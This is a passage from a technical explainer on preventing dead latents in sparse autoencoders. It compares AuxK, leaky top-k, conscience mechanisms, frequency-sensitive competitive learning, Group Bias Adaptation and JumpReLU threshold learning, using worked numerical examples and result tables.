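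Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the values of the chosen dead latents and zeros everywhere else. The usual weight $\alpha$ is 1/32, and $k_{\text{aux}}$ is a power of two near half the number of dimensions, which is 512 for GPT-2 Small. Gao and colleagues found that training wasn't very sensitive to either choice. The extra computation is only about 10%, because the SAE has already calculated every latent's pre-activation.

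Because AuxK reuses the pre-activations, it selects dead latents by how strongly they respond to the whole input, so it doesn't always train the one that fits the residual best. In the toy SAE from the first section, the active latents missed $(0, 0.5, 0)$ of the input $(3, 0.5, 2)$. Suppose latents 2 and 4 are dead and $k_{\text{aux}} = 1$. Latent 2 would reproduce the missing part exactly, but AuxK selects latent 4, because its pre-activation is 1.9 and latent 2's is only 0.5. Latent 4 then contributes $(0, 1.14, 1.52)$, which is far too much, and the gradient moves its encoder vector away from this input. The problem is smaller when $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 512, especially late in training, when there may be fewer than 512 dead latents.

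AuxK avoids the two main problems with leaky learning. It gives live latents no extra pull and stops pulling a dead latent once it becomes active, so the pull doesn't need to shrink on a schedule. Dead latents are also less likely to gather in one place. The average input can be far from zero, which would give them a common center to drift toward, but the average residual should be close to zero once $b_{\text{pre}}$ has adjusted.

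The headline figures for dead latents don't show how much AuxK helps by itself. The figure of up to 90% comes from SAEs with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small, with $k = 32$ and no countermeasures. The figure of 7% comes from the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, which used both AuxK and tied initialization, which starts each latent's encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector. Gao and colleagues credit the combination for most of the reduction. In their GPT-2 experiment, the number of dead latents generally fell after an early spike with either countermeasure or both.

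Tied initialization probably helps because an active latent's encoder vector moves toward the input only if its decoder vector points toward the error. Early in training the SAE reconstructs little, so the error is nearly the whole input. If the two vectors start parallel, a latent that responds to the input also has a decoder vector pointing toward the error, so each win makes it more likely to win again on similar inputs, as in competitive learning. If they start in independent random directions, the encoder vectors of about half the active latents move away from the input.

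AuxK may also interfere with latents for very rare features. A latent that is active less than once in 10 million tokens counts as dead, so AuxK keeps training it on unrelated residuals. Gao and colleagues describe this as roughly a minimum usage frequency. They also report no separate group of rarely used latents like the one Anthropic's researchers found with resampling. But they measured usage on only 15 million tokens, in which a latent active once per 10 million would activate 1.5 times on average, so they could easily have missed such a group.

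### Leaky top-k

A researcher tested a more direct version of leaky learning, called leaky top-k, on OthelloGPT, a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The $k$ largest latents keep their values. The SAE multiplies every other latent's value by $\epsilon/b$, where $b$ is the smallest of the $k$ values kept and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so no losing latent can exceed $\epsilon$.

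With $k = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the toy SAE's two losing latents would have values of 0.125 and 0.475 instead of 0. The squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and all four latents would learn from the input.

The researcher counted the combinations of a board square and its state (empty, own piece or opponent's piece) that at least one latent detected with an AUROC above 0.9. This means that, more than 90% of the time, the latent activates more strongly on a random positive case than on a random negative one.

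| SAE | Combinations detected well | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Best leaky top-k ($k = 70$, $\epsilon = 0.5$) | 45 | 0% |
| Best ordinary TopK ($k = 85$) | 34 | 15.1% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 29 | not reported |

Both TopK SAEs left 13.2% of the variance unexplained. None of the leaky SAEs had dead latents, while all the ordinary TopK SAEs had a significant number.

The lack of dead latents is a more reliable result than the scores, because it held in every run with a leak. Each score is the best from a small search guided partly by guesswork, and the researcher presented the scores only as a reason for further study. The ordinary TopK SAEs also lacked tied initialization, and one of the researchers behind AuxK commented that TopK shouldn't leave any latents dead at this scale if it has it.

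Leaky top-k has a drawback too, since every latent with a positive pre-activation contributes to the reconstruction and the code is no longer truly sparse. The experiment kept $\epsilon$ fixed, but by analogy with neural gas, it could be lowered to zero during training, which would leave an ordinary TopK SAE at the end.

### Soft competition without a decoder

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, tested soft competition without a reconstruction loss. The model is a single linear layer with a ReLU and 64 outputs, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each output $d_j$ counts as a distance, so a low value means a good match. The loss for one input and its gradient are

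$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{64} e^{-d_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}}{\partial d_j} = \frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_m e^{-d_m}}.$$

Each unit's gradient is its responsibility, which is its share of the input. The shares are all positive and add up to 1, so even losing units receive a gradient.

Oursland then added two terms. The variance term, $-\sum_j \log \text{Var}(d_j)$, grows without limit as any unit's output becomes constant. The decorrelation term is the sum of the squared correlations between different units, and this sum is also used to measure redundancy. A unit counts as dead if its output variance is below 0.01. The table's last column converts the reported entropy of the responsibilities into the number of units that would give the same entropy if they shared each input equally.

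| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Units sharing an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft competition only | 64 of 64 | – | 64 |
| Soft competition and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 43 |
| Soft competition, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 | 47 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 7 |

With soft competition alone, every unit died, though not from losing. A ReLU output can't go below zero, so the loss is lowest when all 64 distances are zero on every input. The units can reach this state by becoming completely inactive, after which they share every input equally. This can't happen in neural gas, because its distances are between points, and one point can't be at zero distance from many different inputs. The result therefore shows only that soft competition fails when units can bring their distances to zero by becoming inactive, not that it fails in general.

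The variance term revived all the units but left many of them redundant. The redundancy of 1,875 over 4,032 pairs (counting each pair twice) corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68, so Oursland's description of these units as nearly identical is a little strong. With the decorrelation term, the typical correlation fell to about 0.08.

The last row is the most informative about dead latents because, even without soft competition, the other two terms gave no dead units and almost no redundancy. Soft competition spread each input over more units, but the ablation doesn't measure whether that made the features better. A linear classifier recognized digits with 93.4% accuracy from the full model's outputs, 90.3% from a standard SAE's, and about 92% from the raw pixels. But the standard SAE had only 64 latents for 784 pixels and used half of them on each input, so it was a poor example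 of a sparse autoencoder.

Oursland argues that a decoder normally prevents collapse, because inputs that need a dead latent have a higher reconstruction error, and the gradient from that error revives the latent. In a ReLU or TopK SAE, that gradient doesn't reach the dead latent, so Gao and colleagues needed an extra loss to provide one. Reconstruction does rule out the collapse in the first row of the table, since an SAE with every latent inactive would reconstruct every input as the same vector.

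The two extra terms would be difficult to use in a large SAE. An SAE with 16 million latents has about 130 trillion pairs to decorrelate. The variance term also penalizes units that vary little within a batch, which was 128 images in this experiment. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would be constant in almost every batch of that size, so the term would push it to activate on inputs where the feature is absent.

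## Does it help to make all units win equally often?

Leaky learning and neural gas let several units learn from each input. A conscience mechanism still updates only one unit per input, but it handicaps frequent winners until all units win about equally often. This brings dead units into use quickly. However, equal win rates don't generally minimize reconstruction error, and they are a poor fit when some features are far more common than others. Recent SAE methods therefore limit how often each latent is active without making all latents equally active.

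### DeSieno's conscience

Rumelhart and Zipser had already tried giving each unit a threshold that rises when the unit wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno developed this into a rule meant to give each of $N$ units a share $1/N$ of the wins. For every input $x$, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Find the nearest unit, and set $y_i = 1$ for that unit and $y_i = 0$ for the others.
2. Update every unit's running win rate, $p_i \leftarrow p_i + B\,(y_i - p_i)$.
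3. Give every unit the bias $b_i = C\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - p_i\right)$.
4. Find the unit with the smallest $\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - b_i$, and move it a fraction $A$ of the way to the input.

The constant $B$ has to be small, or the win rates will follow chance runs in the data. DeSieno used 0.0001, which makes $p_i$ an average over roughly the last 10,000 inputs.

The running rate $p_i$ counts wins in the first competition, which doesn't use the biases. A dead unit that wins only because of its bias moves toward the data, but it keeps the bias until it starts to win without it. If $p_i$ counted wins in the second competition instead, a unit could reach its $1/N$ share of wins through its bias alone, then lose most of that share once the bias was gone.

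In the experiments, $N$ was 15 and $C$ was 10. A unit that never wins eventually has a bias of $10/15 = 0.67$, and a unit that wins half the inputs eventually has a bias of $10\,(1/15 - 1/2) = -4.33$. This difference of 5 outweighs any difference in squared distance, which is at most 1 because inputs and units all lie between 0 and 1. The biases approach these values slowly. If every running rate starts at $1/15$, the two biases after 3,200 inputs are 0.18 and −1.19, but their difference of 1.37 is already enough to decide every contest between the two units.

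A dead unit's bias can't exceed $C/N$, which is tiny in a large network. With 24,576 units and the same $C$, it is at most 0.0004, while a unit that wins half the inputs has a bias of about −5, so the rule works almost entirely by handicapping frequent winners.

### The 15-unit experiments

DeSieno tested the conscience on the same skewed data as ordinary competitive learning, and again started all the units at a single point. With a learning rate of 0.03, the conscience produced roughly equal win rates after 3,200 inputs, while ordinary learning still hadn't distributed its units properly after 32,000. The conscience also produced roughly equal win rates at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.10, the two settings that had left units dead before.

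With the conscience mechanism, units also easily crossed the gap in the data that only one unit had crossed under ordinary learning. If the gap came from discarding inputs, equal shares of wins would put about ten of the 15 units on the far side.

These experiments are good evidence that a conscience can rescue units from a bad start. But the start was unusually bad, and starting the units at randomly chosen inputs would have avoided much of the problem. DeSieno also judged the results by how equal the win rates were, which the rule directly controls, and didn't report the reconstruction error.

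DeSieno notes that the biases never quite disappear, so units in dense regions keep a slight handicap even after long training. Villmann and Claussen, in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas*, cite later work that found the algorithm unstable. One possible cause is that the running average changes slowly, so a unit that has begun to win too often still has the favorable bias from when it rarely won.

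### Multiplying the distance by the number of wins

In 1990, Ahalt, Krishnamurthy, Chen and Melton introduced a simpler rule, frequency-sensitive competitive learning (FSCL). According to Watkins and Tummala's *Multiple Stage Vector Quantization Using Competitive Learning*, the network multiplies each unit's distance from the input by the number of times the unit has won, and the unit with the smallest product wins. For example, a unit at distance 1 that has won nine times has a product of 9, so it loses to a unit at distance 5 that has won once and has a product of 5.

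If all counts start at 1, a dead unit must win eventually, however far it is from the input, because its rivals' counts keep growing. The exception is when a rival matches the input exactly, since its distance multiplied by its count is then zero. A conscience avoids this exception because a large enough bias can override even a perfect match.

FSCL can also assign an input to a unit even when a nearer unit lies between them. Suppose a unit at 0 on a line has won three times and a unit at 4 has won once. The unit at 0 then wins only inputs between −2 and 1, so an input at −3 goes to the unit at 4, which is more than twice as far away.

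Watkins and Tummala report that FSCL used the units remarkably evenly and gave nearly the same results as the Linde–Buzo–Gray algorithm. FSCL needed fewer passes through the data for small codebooks but more for large ones, which would be a disadvantage at the size of an SAE.

### Equal wins and squared error

The main objection to equal win rates comes from an older result about where code vectors should go. Gersho (1979), in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*, considers a codebook so large that the density of the data, $p(x)$, hardly varies within any one cell. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the density of code vectors, scaled so that it integrates to 1. A cell near $x$ then has a volume of about $1/(N\lambda(x))$. In $d$ dimensions, its width is proportional to the $d$th root of its volume, and its mean squared error to the square of its width. The total error is therefore

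$$D \;\propto\; N^{-2/d} \int p(x)\,\lambda(x)^{-2/d}\,dx.$$

With $N$ fixed, this is smallest when

$$\lambda(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{d/(d+2)}.$$

The exponent is less than 1, so the code vectors should be more evenly spread than the data. At the optimum, every cell contributes equally to the total error, but cells in dense regions still win most often. Gersho's derivation is heuristic and assumes that the best cells all have nearly the same shape. Its result agrees with an earlier one by Zador.

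In one dimension the exponent is $1/3$, so where the data are eight times as dense, the code vectors should be only twice as dense. Suppose the data fill two intervals of equal length, with a density ratio of 8:1, and the codebook has 90 code vectors. Equal win rates put 80 in the dense interval and 10 in the other. The split with the lowest error is 60 and 30. Equal win rates give 3.4 times that error, while ignoring the density and putting 45 in each interval gives 1.3 times.

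The objection weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The table extends the example to two regions of equal volume with the same 8:1 ratio.

| Dimensions | Best ratio of code vectors | Ratio of win rates at the optimum | Extra error from equal win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 238% |
| 2 | 2.8 : 1 | 2.8 : 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 5.7 : 1 | 1.4 : 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 7.7 : 1 | 1.04 : 1 | almost none |

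As Villmann and Claussen point out, the relevant dimension is the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be far smaller than the length of the input vector. If a language model's activations vary in hundreds of directions, the formula implies that equal win rates should do almost no harm. But the formula assumes small cells, and just halving the range of the data along each of 100 directions takes $2^{100}$ code vectors. The formula is therefore a poor guide to whether equal win rates would harm an SAE.

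Experiments on images suggest that equalizing wins can still increase error substantially with a moderate number of units. Choy and Siu, in *Distortion Sensitive Competitive Learning for Vector Quantizer Design*, changed one line of FSCL so that it adds up the squared errors on the inputs a unit wins instead of counting its wins. This equalizes error across units. They compared the two methods on blocks of 4 by 4 pixels from the standard test image "Lena". With 32 code vectors, the results were almost the same. With 1,024, the signal-to-noise ratio was 28.75 decibels for their method and 27.65 for FSCL, so FSCL's squared error was 29% higher. They measured this on the image they had trained on, but their method also beat FSCL at that size on the other three images.

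The 29% difference is far larger than the table suggests for 16 dimensions. Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so the blocks probably vary in fewer than 16 directions, and smooth blocks may be far more than eight times as common as textured ones.

FSCL doesn't quite equalize win rates, as it happens. Galanopoulos and Ahalt (1996), in *Codeword Distribution for Frequency Sensitive Competitive Learning with One-Dimensional Input Data*, proved that its code vectors follow a power of the data density when there are many of them. If the multiplier is the win rate raised to the power $\beta$, Villmann and Claussen give the exponent as

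$$\frac{3\beta + 1}{3\beta + 3}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ there is no handicap, and the exponent is $1/3$, the best value for squared error. The usual rule has $\beta = 1$ and an exponent of $2/3$, so a region with 8 times the data density gets 4 times the density of units. Equal win rates need an exponent of 1, which the rule only approaches as $\beta$ becomes very large.

DeSieno called equal win rates optimal, and they are if the goal is for the winner's identity to convey as much information as possible. *Entropy Maximization* explains that equal win rates maximize the entropy of that identity. Fritzke (1997) notes in *Goals of Competitive Learning* that the goals people set for these systems are often mutually exclusive. SAE users instead want each latent to correspond to a feature.

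### Features with very different frequencies

For that goal, equal rates have a problem that extra dimensions don't fix. In an SAE with 24,576 latents and $k = 32$, the average latent is active on 0.13% of inputs. If every latent had to match that average, a feature present in 5% of inputs would need about 38 latents, each handling a different part of it. A latent for a feature present in one input out of 100,000 would have to be active 130 times as often as the feature occurs, so more than 99% of its activity would be on inputs without the feature.

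Early cell-based theory doesn't address the effect on interpretability. In that theory, a code vector has no correct frequency of its own, so whether a region of the data gets one cell or ten affects only the error. But if a model represents a concept as one direction, splitting that concept across 38 latents makes a sparse autoencoder's dictionary harder to interpret, even if the reconstruction improves.

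### Letting each latent choose its inputs

TopK chooses the $k$ latents with the highest values for each input. The lifetime sparsity rule in Makhzani and Frey's *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) chooses inputs for each latent. It keeps only the largest few percent of a latent's values across a batch and sets the others to zero. With 100 images in a batch and a rate of 5%, every latent is active on exactly five images, as long as those five values are positive. Every latent therefore learns from every batch, which Makhzani and Frey describe as crucial for avoiding dead latents.

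The toy SAE from the first section shows what can go wrong. For the inputs $(3, 0.5, 2)$ and $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$, its four latents have these scores:

| Latent | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.78 |

If each latent keeps only its larger score, all four are active on the first input and none is left to reconstruct the second. Larger batches and dictionaries make this unlikely, but the rule doesn't guarantee that every input will have an active latent.

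Makhzani and Frey found that raising lifetime sparsity in their image networks produced rare but useful features and improved classification. Beyond a certain point, the features became too rare and too varied to divide images into parts. Lifetime sparsity sets the same activation rate for every latent, so it has the same weakness as a conscience. The rate also can't go below one input per batch. With batches of 8,192 tokens, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens is missing from more than 99% of batches, yet its latent would still have to activate on a token in each one.

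Ayonrinde's *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) brings the idea to SAEs. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent can be active on at most a set number of tokens, but the number of latents per token can vary. Difficult tokens can then use more latents than easy ones, which TopK doesn't allow.

### Group Bias Adaptation

Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), the method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), uses the main component of the conscience mechanism, a bias that depends on past activity, but varies the target. It divides the latents into equal groups and gives each group $g$ its own target frequency $p_g$. The targets fall by a constant factor from one group to the next. The paper's example is halving, which would give 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The main experiments used ten groups with targets from 0.1 to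 0.001, so each target was about 0.6 times the one before.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. The optimizer updates every weight except the encoder biases. GBA sets those itself every 50 steps, using three quantities that it measures on a buffer of recent inputs:

- $\hat p_i$, the fraction of inputs on which latent $i$ was active
- $r_i$, the latent's highest pre-activation, or zero if none was positive
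- $\bar r_g$, the average of $r_i$ over the latents in the group that were active at least once.

It then changes the biases by this rule:

$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_-\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat p_i > p_g \\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+\, \bar r_g,\; 0) & \text{if } \hat p_i < \varepsilon \\ b_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both step sizes, $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$, were 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-6}$. Suppose a latent with a target of 0.1 was active on 30% of inputs, with a bias of −0.1 and a highest pre-activation of 0.5. The update lowers its bias by 0.005, to −0.105. Lowering the bias by 0.5 would have silenced the latent on the whole buffer, so each update makes 1% of the change needed to silence it. A dead latent has no positive pre-activation to determine how far its bias moves, so the update uses the group's average. If that average is 0.4, the bias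 rises by 0.004.

GBA doesn't adjust latents whose activation frequency is between $\varepsilon$ and the target $p_g$. The buffer held about 40,000 tokens, so the lowest possible nonzero frequency was 0.000025, and only latents that hadn't been active at all fell below $\varepsilon$. The target is therefore only an upper limit. A conscience mechanism helps every unit that wins less than its share to win more often, but a GBA latent with a target of 0.1 can stay at 0.001 indefinitely.

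The two clamps keep the biases between −1 and 0. At a bias of zero, a latent with a random direction is active on about half of all inputs, so there is little reason to go higher. The lower clamp stops GBA from continually lowering the biases of latents whose features are more common than the highest target. Chen and colleagues found several latents in the trained SAEs with frequencies above 0.1. They scale every input to length 1, which keeps typical pre-activations well below 1, so a bias of −1 already makes it very hard for a latent to activate.

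The lower clamp also stops a feedback loop observed in training. When $b_{\text{pre}}$ drifted away from zero, some latents developed weights that opposed it and became active too often. GBA lowered their biases, their weights grew to compensate, and GBA lowered the biases again.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every true feature. For each feature, at least one latent ends up pointing in almost exactly the same direction after a fixed number of steps. They describe this as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. It requires strong assumptions about the data:

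- Each input is a sum of a few features with positive coefficients.
- The feature directions are random.
- Two features seldom occur together. The share of one feature's inputs that also contain another has to be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.
- All features are about equally common.

The last assumption removes the problem that the groups are meant to solve, and the simplified method has only one group. The researchers also fix the bias in advance at a value that gives the target frequency, rather than letting it adapt. They argue that pre-activations keep nearly the same distribution during the few steps that the theorem covers.

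Features in language seem to occur together more often than this limit allows. In a test with 256 artificial features, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. With 66,000 features the limit would be 0.4%, and a feature for Paris surely shares more than 0.4% of its inputs with a feature for France.

The proof also scales the SAE's output down almost to zero. The reconstruction then removes almost nothing from the input, so each latent learns as if it were alone. Nothing pushes latents toward different features, so the proof needs an enormous number of random starting directions to ensure that every feature gets one. In a typical experiment, with 384 features, three per input and a target of 0.01, the theorem's condition requires roughly 400 million latents, but about 1,000 were enough in practice. Chen and colleagues explain that once a latent has learned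 a feature, the reconstruction removes that feature from the error, so other latents learn different features.

According to the theory, latents should be able to learn a feature with frequency $f$ if their target lies above $f$ and below roughly $\sqrt{f}$, or below $f$ times the number of dimensions if that is smaller. Where the $\sqrt{f}$ limit applies, a target of 0.001 suits features that occur anywhere from once in a thousand inputs to once in a million. If this carries over to real activations, the targets don't have to be precise.

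### Results on artificial data and Qwen2.5-1.5B

The clearest test of the groups used artificial data in which half the features were rarer than the other half. With one group, the SAE recovered considerably fewer of the rare features once they were less than 30% as common as the others. With four groups, it still recovered a good portion of them even when they were less than 10% as common. The groups gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency. Both results fit the idea that groups help by matching frequencies.

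In another test, GBA recovered nearly all of 4,096 features. It also used about three latents per input, which was the true number, though it had not been given that number. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had set the groups' targets between 0.0001 and 0.001, a range that already included each feature's true frequency of about 0.0007.

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on activations from three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each SAE made eight passes over about 100 million tokens of computer code or Wikipedia text. All the SAEs used JumpReLU, including the TopK and L1 ones.

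For the same fraction of active latents, GBA's reconstruction error was about equal to TopK's and clearly lower than the L1 penalty's. GBA also beat its single-group version in every experiment, which is the best evidence on a real model that the groups help. JumpReLU was essential to this result. GBA did much worse with ReLU because the lower biases also shrank the latents' values, so the SAE needed more latents to compensate.

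The ceilings seem to have been loose. If every latent had been active at its target frequency, an average input would have activated about 1,600 latents. GBA's error was close to that of TopK with $k = 300$, so the actual number was probably nearer 300.

Chen and colleagues say the method needs almost no tuning. On one layer, they varied the number of groups and the highest and lowest targets. A highest target of 0.05 increased the error, presumably because it limited the most common features. When the highest target was above 0.05 and there were at least ten groups, the other settings made little difference.

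The evidence on agreement between seeds is weaker. The researchers trained each type of SAE three times and counted how many latents from the first run had a close match in both of the others, using cosine similarity cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. They included only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of the 66,000 latents (about 200 or 33), ranked either by highest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the latent's usual level.

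| Latents compared | Best agreement | Worst agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.3% by highest activation | L1 | TopK |
| Top 0.05% by highest activation | GBA | TopK |
| Top 0.3% by how far it stands out | L1 | TopK |
| Top 0.05% by how far it stands out | L1 | TopK |

GBA was consistently more stable than TopK at a similar error. But the old L1 penalty did better in three of the four comparisons, and the one GBA won was based on about 33 latents from a single layer. Other changes to training also raise agreement, some without adjusting the biases. These results don't show how stable the remaining 99.7% of latents were.

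### Do the groups remove the guess?

Choi and Horowitz had already described a way to give units unequal shares of the wins in *Topology Preserving Neural Networks that Achieve a Prescribed Feature Map Probability Density*. Their rule trains a one-dimensional network until its wins follow whatever distribution the user prescribes. It works even if the distribution of the inputs is unknown, but the user still has to know which distribution of wins to prescribe.

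GBA needs less knowledge than that, because its targets are ceilings and the range of suitable targets is wide. It answers the objection to equal rates fairly well for common features, but the number of latents to provide at each level of frequency must still be guessed. Equal groups give 6,600 latents to each of the ten levels. If the number of features more common than $f$ were proportional to $1/f$, the lowest level would contain about 100 times as many features as the highest. By the theory's limits, a latent with a target of 0.1 is unsuited to features with frequencies below 0.01, so many latents in the top groups might split common features into several versions.

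Very rare features have the opposite problem. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens is absent from about 96% of 40,000-token buffers. After each such buffer, GBA treats the feature's latent as dead and raises its bias, until the latent starts to respond to something else. AuxK puts similar pressure only on latents that are active less than once in 10 million tokens, so GBA's minimum frequency is several hundred times higher than AuxK's.

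A direct test would use artificial data with groups of unequal size and frequencies spread over four or five orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues' imbalanced data had only two frequency levels, and the comparison they describe covers ratios up to slightly over ten to one.

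## What goes wrong when thresholds change during training?

A conscience and Group Bias Adaptation both adjust how easily a unit or latent becomes active according to how often it has been active. Any such rule creates a feedback loop. The threshold determines which inputs a latent learns from, and what it learns changes its scores, which changes how often it passes the threshold. A threshold that moves too fast makes usage swing between too much and none, while one that moves too slowly can leave a dead latent dead for most of training. JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds from the loss instead of a usage target, but this does not help a latent that is already dead.

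### A threshold that follows usage

The simplest rule compares a latent's measured usage frequency $\hat p$ with a target $p$, and moves the threshold in proportion to the difference:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\hat p - p).$$

Suppose a latent's pre-activations are uniform between 0 and 1 and it should be active on 10% of inputs, so the right threshold is 0.9. The table shows two such latents. One starts with a threshold of 0.5, so it is active too often, and the other starts with a threshold of 2, so it is dead.

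| Step size $\eta$ | Usage of the overactive latent after 0 to 6 updates | Updates until the dead latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50%, 49.6%, 49.2%, 48.8%, 48.4%, 48.0%, 47.7% | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 50%, 30%, 20%, 15%, 12.5%, 11.3%, 10.6% | 21 |
| 3 | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 20%, 0%, 20% | 4 |

With a step size of 3, the first update raises the overactive latent's threshold from 0.5 to 1.7, above every score. The threshold then falls by 0.3 per update until it reaches 0.8, after which it alternates between 0.8 and 1.1 forever, and usage alternates between 20% and 0%. Average usage is exactly 10%, so the rule would appear to work if usage were counted over many updates.

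With a target of 10%, the threshold rises much faster than it falls because usage can be 90 percentage points above the target but at most 10 points below it. Lower targets make this worse. With a target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.5, the dead latent would need about 2,000 updates to recover instead of 21.

A step size $\eta$ that works for one latent can make another latent's threshold oscillate if that latent's scores are crowded around the threshold. Close to the target, each update multiplies the error in the threshold by $1 - \eta f$, where $f$ is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold. The error shrinks only if $\eta f$ is between 0 and 2.

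This example keeps the scores fixed, but in training they change as the latent learns. If the encoder vector doubles in length, the scores run from 0 to 2, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 55% usage instead of 10%. Chen and colleagues saw similar growth create a loop in Group Bias Adaptation, where the weights grew to offset the falling biases and the method then lowered the biases again.

### Thresholds in competitive learning

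In Rumelhart and Zipser's version, a unit raises its threshold when it wins and lowers it when it loses. They pictured the threshold as a circle around the unit's weight vector. The circle grows with every loss and shrinks with every win, and the unit whose circle is nearest to the input wins. A unit that keeps losing eventually has a circle large enough to reach some of the data.

They didn't need to choose a target. Suppose each win raises a threshold by $u$ and each loss lowers it by $v$. A unit that wins a fraction $p$ of inputs then changes its threshold by an average of

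$$p\,u - (1-p)\,v = p\,(u+v) - v$$

per input. Since one unit always wins, only the differences between thresholds matter, and these stop changing only when every unit has the same $p$. With $N$ units, that is $1/N$, whatever the values of $u$ and $v$.

Rumelhart and Zipser reported that adjusting thresholds during training gave essentially similar behavior to leaky learning. But they found the threshold method harder to analyze and warned that it might distort learning somewhat. For example, a unit with a low threshold can win an input that another unit represents better, and then move its weights toward that input.

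### Földiák's network

In 1990, Földiák described a network in which several units can be active on the same input, as in an SAE. Each unit's output $y_i$ is 0 or 1. An active unit moves its weights toward the input, as in competitive learning, and two further rules control the activity:

$$\Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -\alpha\,(y_i\,y_j - p^2).$$

The first rule adjusts the threshold $t_i$ to keep the unit's activation frequency near the target $p$. If $p$ is 0.1, the threshold rises nine times as much when the unit is active as it falls when the unit is inactive, so the changes balance when the unit is active on a tenth of inputs.

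The second rule adjusts a connection $w_{ij}$ through which units $i$ and $j$ inhibit each other. Thresholds alone can't prevent duplicates, because two identical units that are each active on 10% of inputs both meet the target. They would be active together on 10% of inputs, while independent units would be active together on only 1%, so the inhibition grows until the two units respond to different inputs. The network resets any positive connection to zero, so units never excite each other.

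Földiák showed that the method worked on two simple problems. According to Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020), many later sparse coding networks used the same kind of inhibition, at first with continuous outputs and then with spiking neurons.

The inhibition would take a lot of computation in an SAE. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and each unit's output depends on the others, so the network has to settle into a stable state for every input. The reconstruction error in an SAE already does part of what the inhibition does, since it contains little of any feature that a latent has learned. Földiák's single target firing rate has the same weakness as a conscience mechanism when features differ greatly in frequency.

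### JumpReLU thresholds have no usage target

The JumpReLU SAE loss includes a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, and a latent's threshold settles where activating it reduces the reconstruction error by exactly $\lambda$. In the simplest case, a single latent has a decoder vector of length 1, and its score $a$ is the correct value. Leaving it inactive adds $a^2$ to the squared error, and activating it adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so the best threshold is $\sqrt\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 whether the feature occurs in half of all inputs or in one out of a million, so the penalty avoids the main objection to equal usage.

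Training can't find this threshold by ordinary gradient descent, because the loss on a single input almost always has zero gradient with respect to it. The average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, however, because a slight increase in the threshold switches off the latent on a small fraction of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat x)\;\big|\; a_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, f_i(\theta_i).$$

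Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, $a_i$ its pre-activation, and $f_i$ the density of its pre-activations. The expectation is the increase in reconstruction error from switching off the latent on inputs where $a_i$ is exactly at the threshold. The threshold falls if this increase exceeds $\lambda$ and rises otherwise.

### The kernel bandwidth

No input in a batch is likely to be exactly at the threshold, so the researchers use inputs close to it. In their SAEs, every input whose pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contributes equally to the estimate, and the others contribute nothing. The width $\varepsilon$ of this window is the kernel bandwidth. A bandwidth that is too small makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall inside the window, while one that is too large biases the estimate by including inputs that aren't borderline.

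Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models and layers. They used batches of 4,096 inputs. If a latent is active on 0.1% of inputs, with values spread evenly up to 0.5, the density of its scores is about 0.002, so an input falls inside the window around the threshold about once every 120 batches. With a bandwidth of 0.01, this would happen about once every 12 batches, but the window would be ten times as wide as the threshold's starting value, which was also 0.001.

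Other window shapes, including a smooth Gaussian, gave similar results. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the same method to learn thresholds.

A dead latent's threshold gets no gradient if all the latent's scores fall below the window. Földiák's rule would keep lowering the threshold until the unit became active, but here both the threshold and the encoder vector stay fixed. Even so, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. They made latents less likely to die early by starting with very low thresholds and with encoder vectors that matched the decoder vectors, and by raising the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 10,000 steps.

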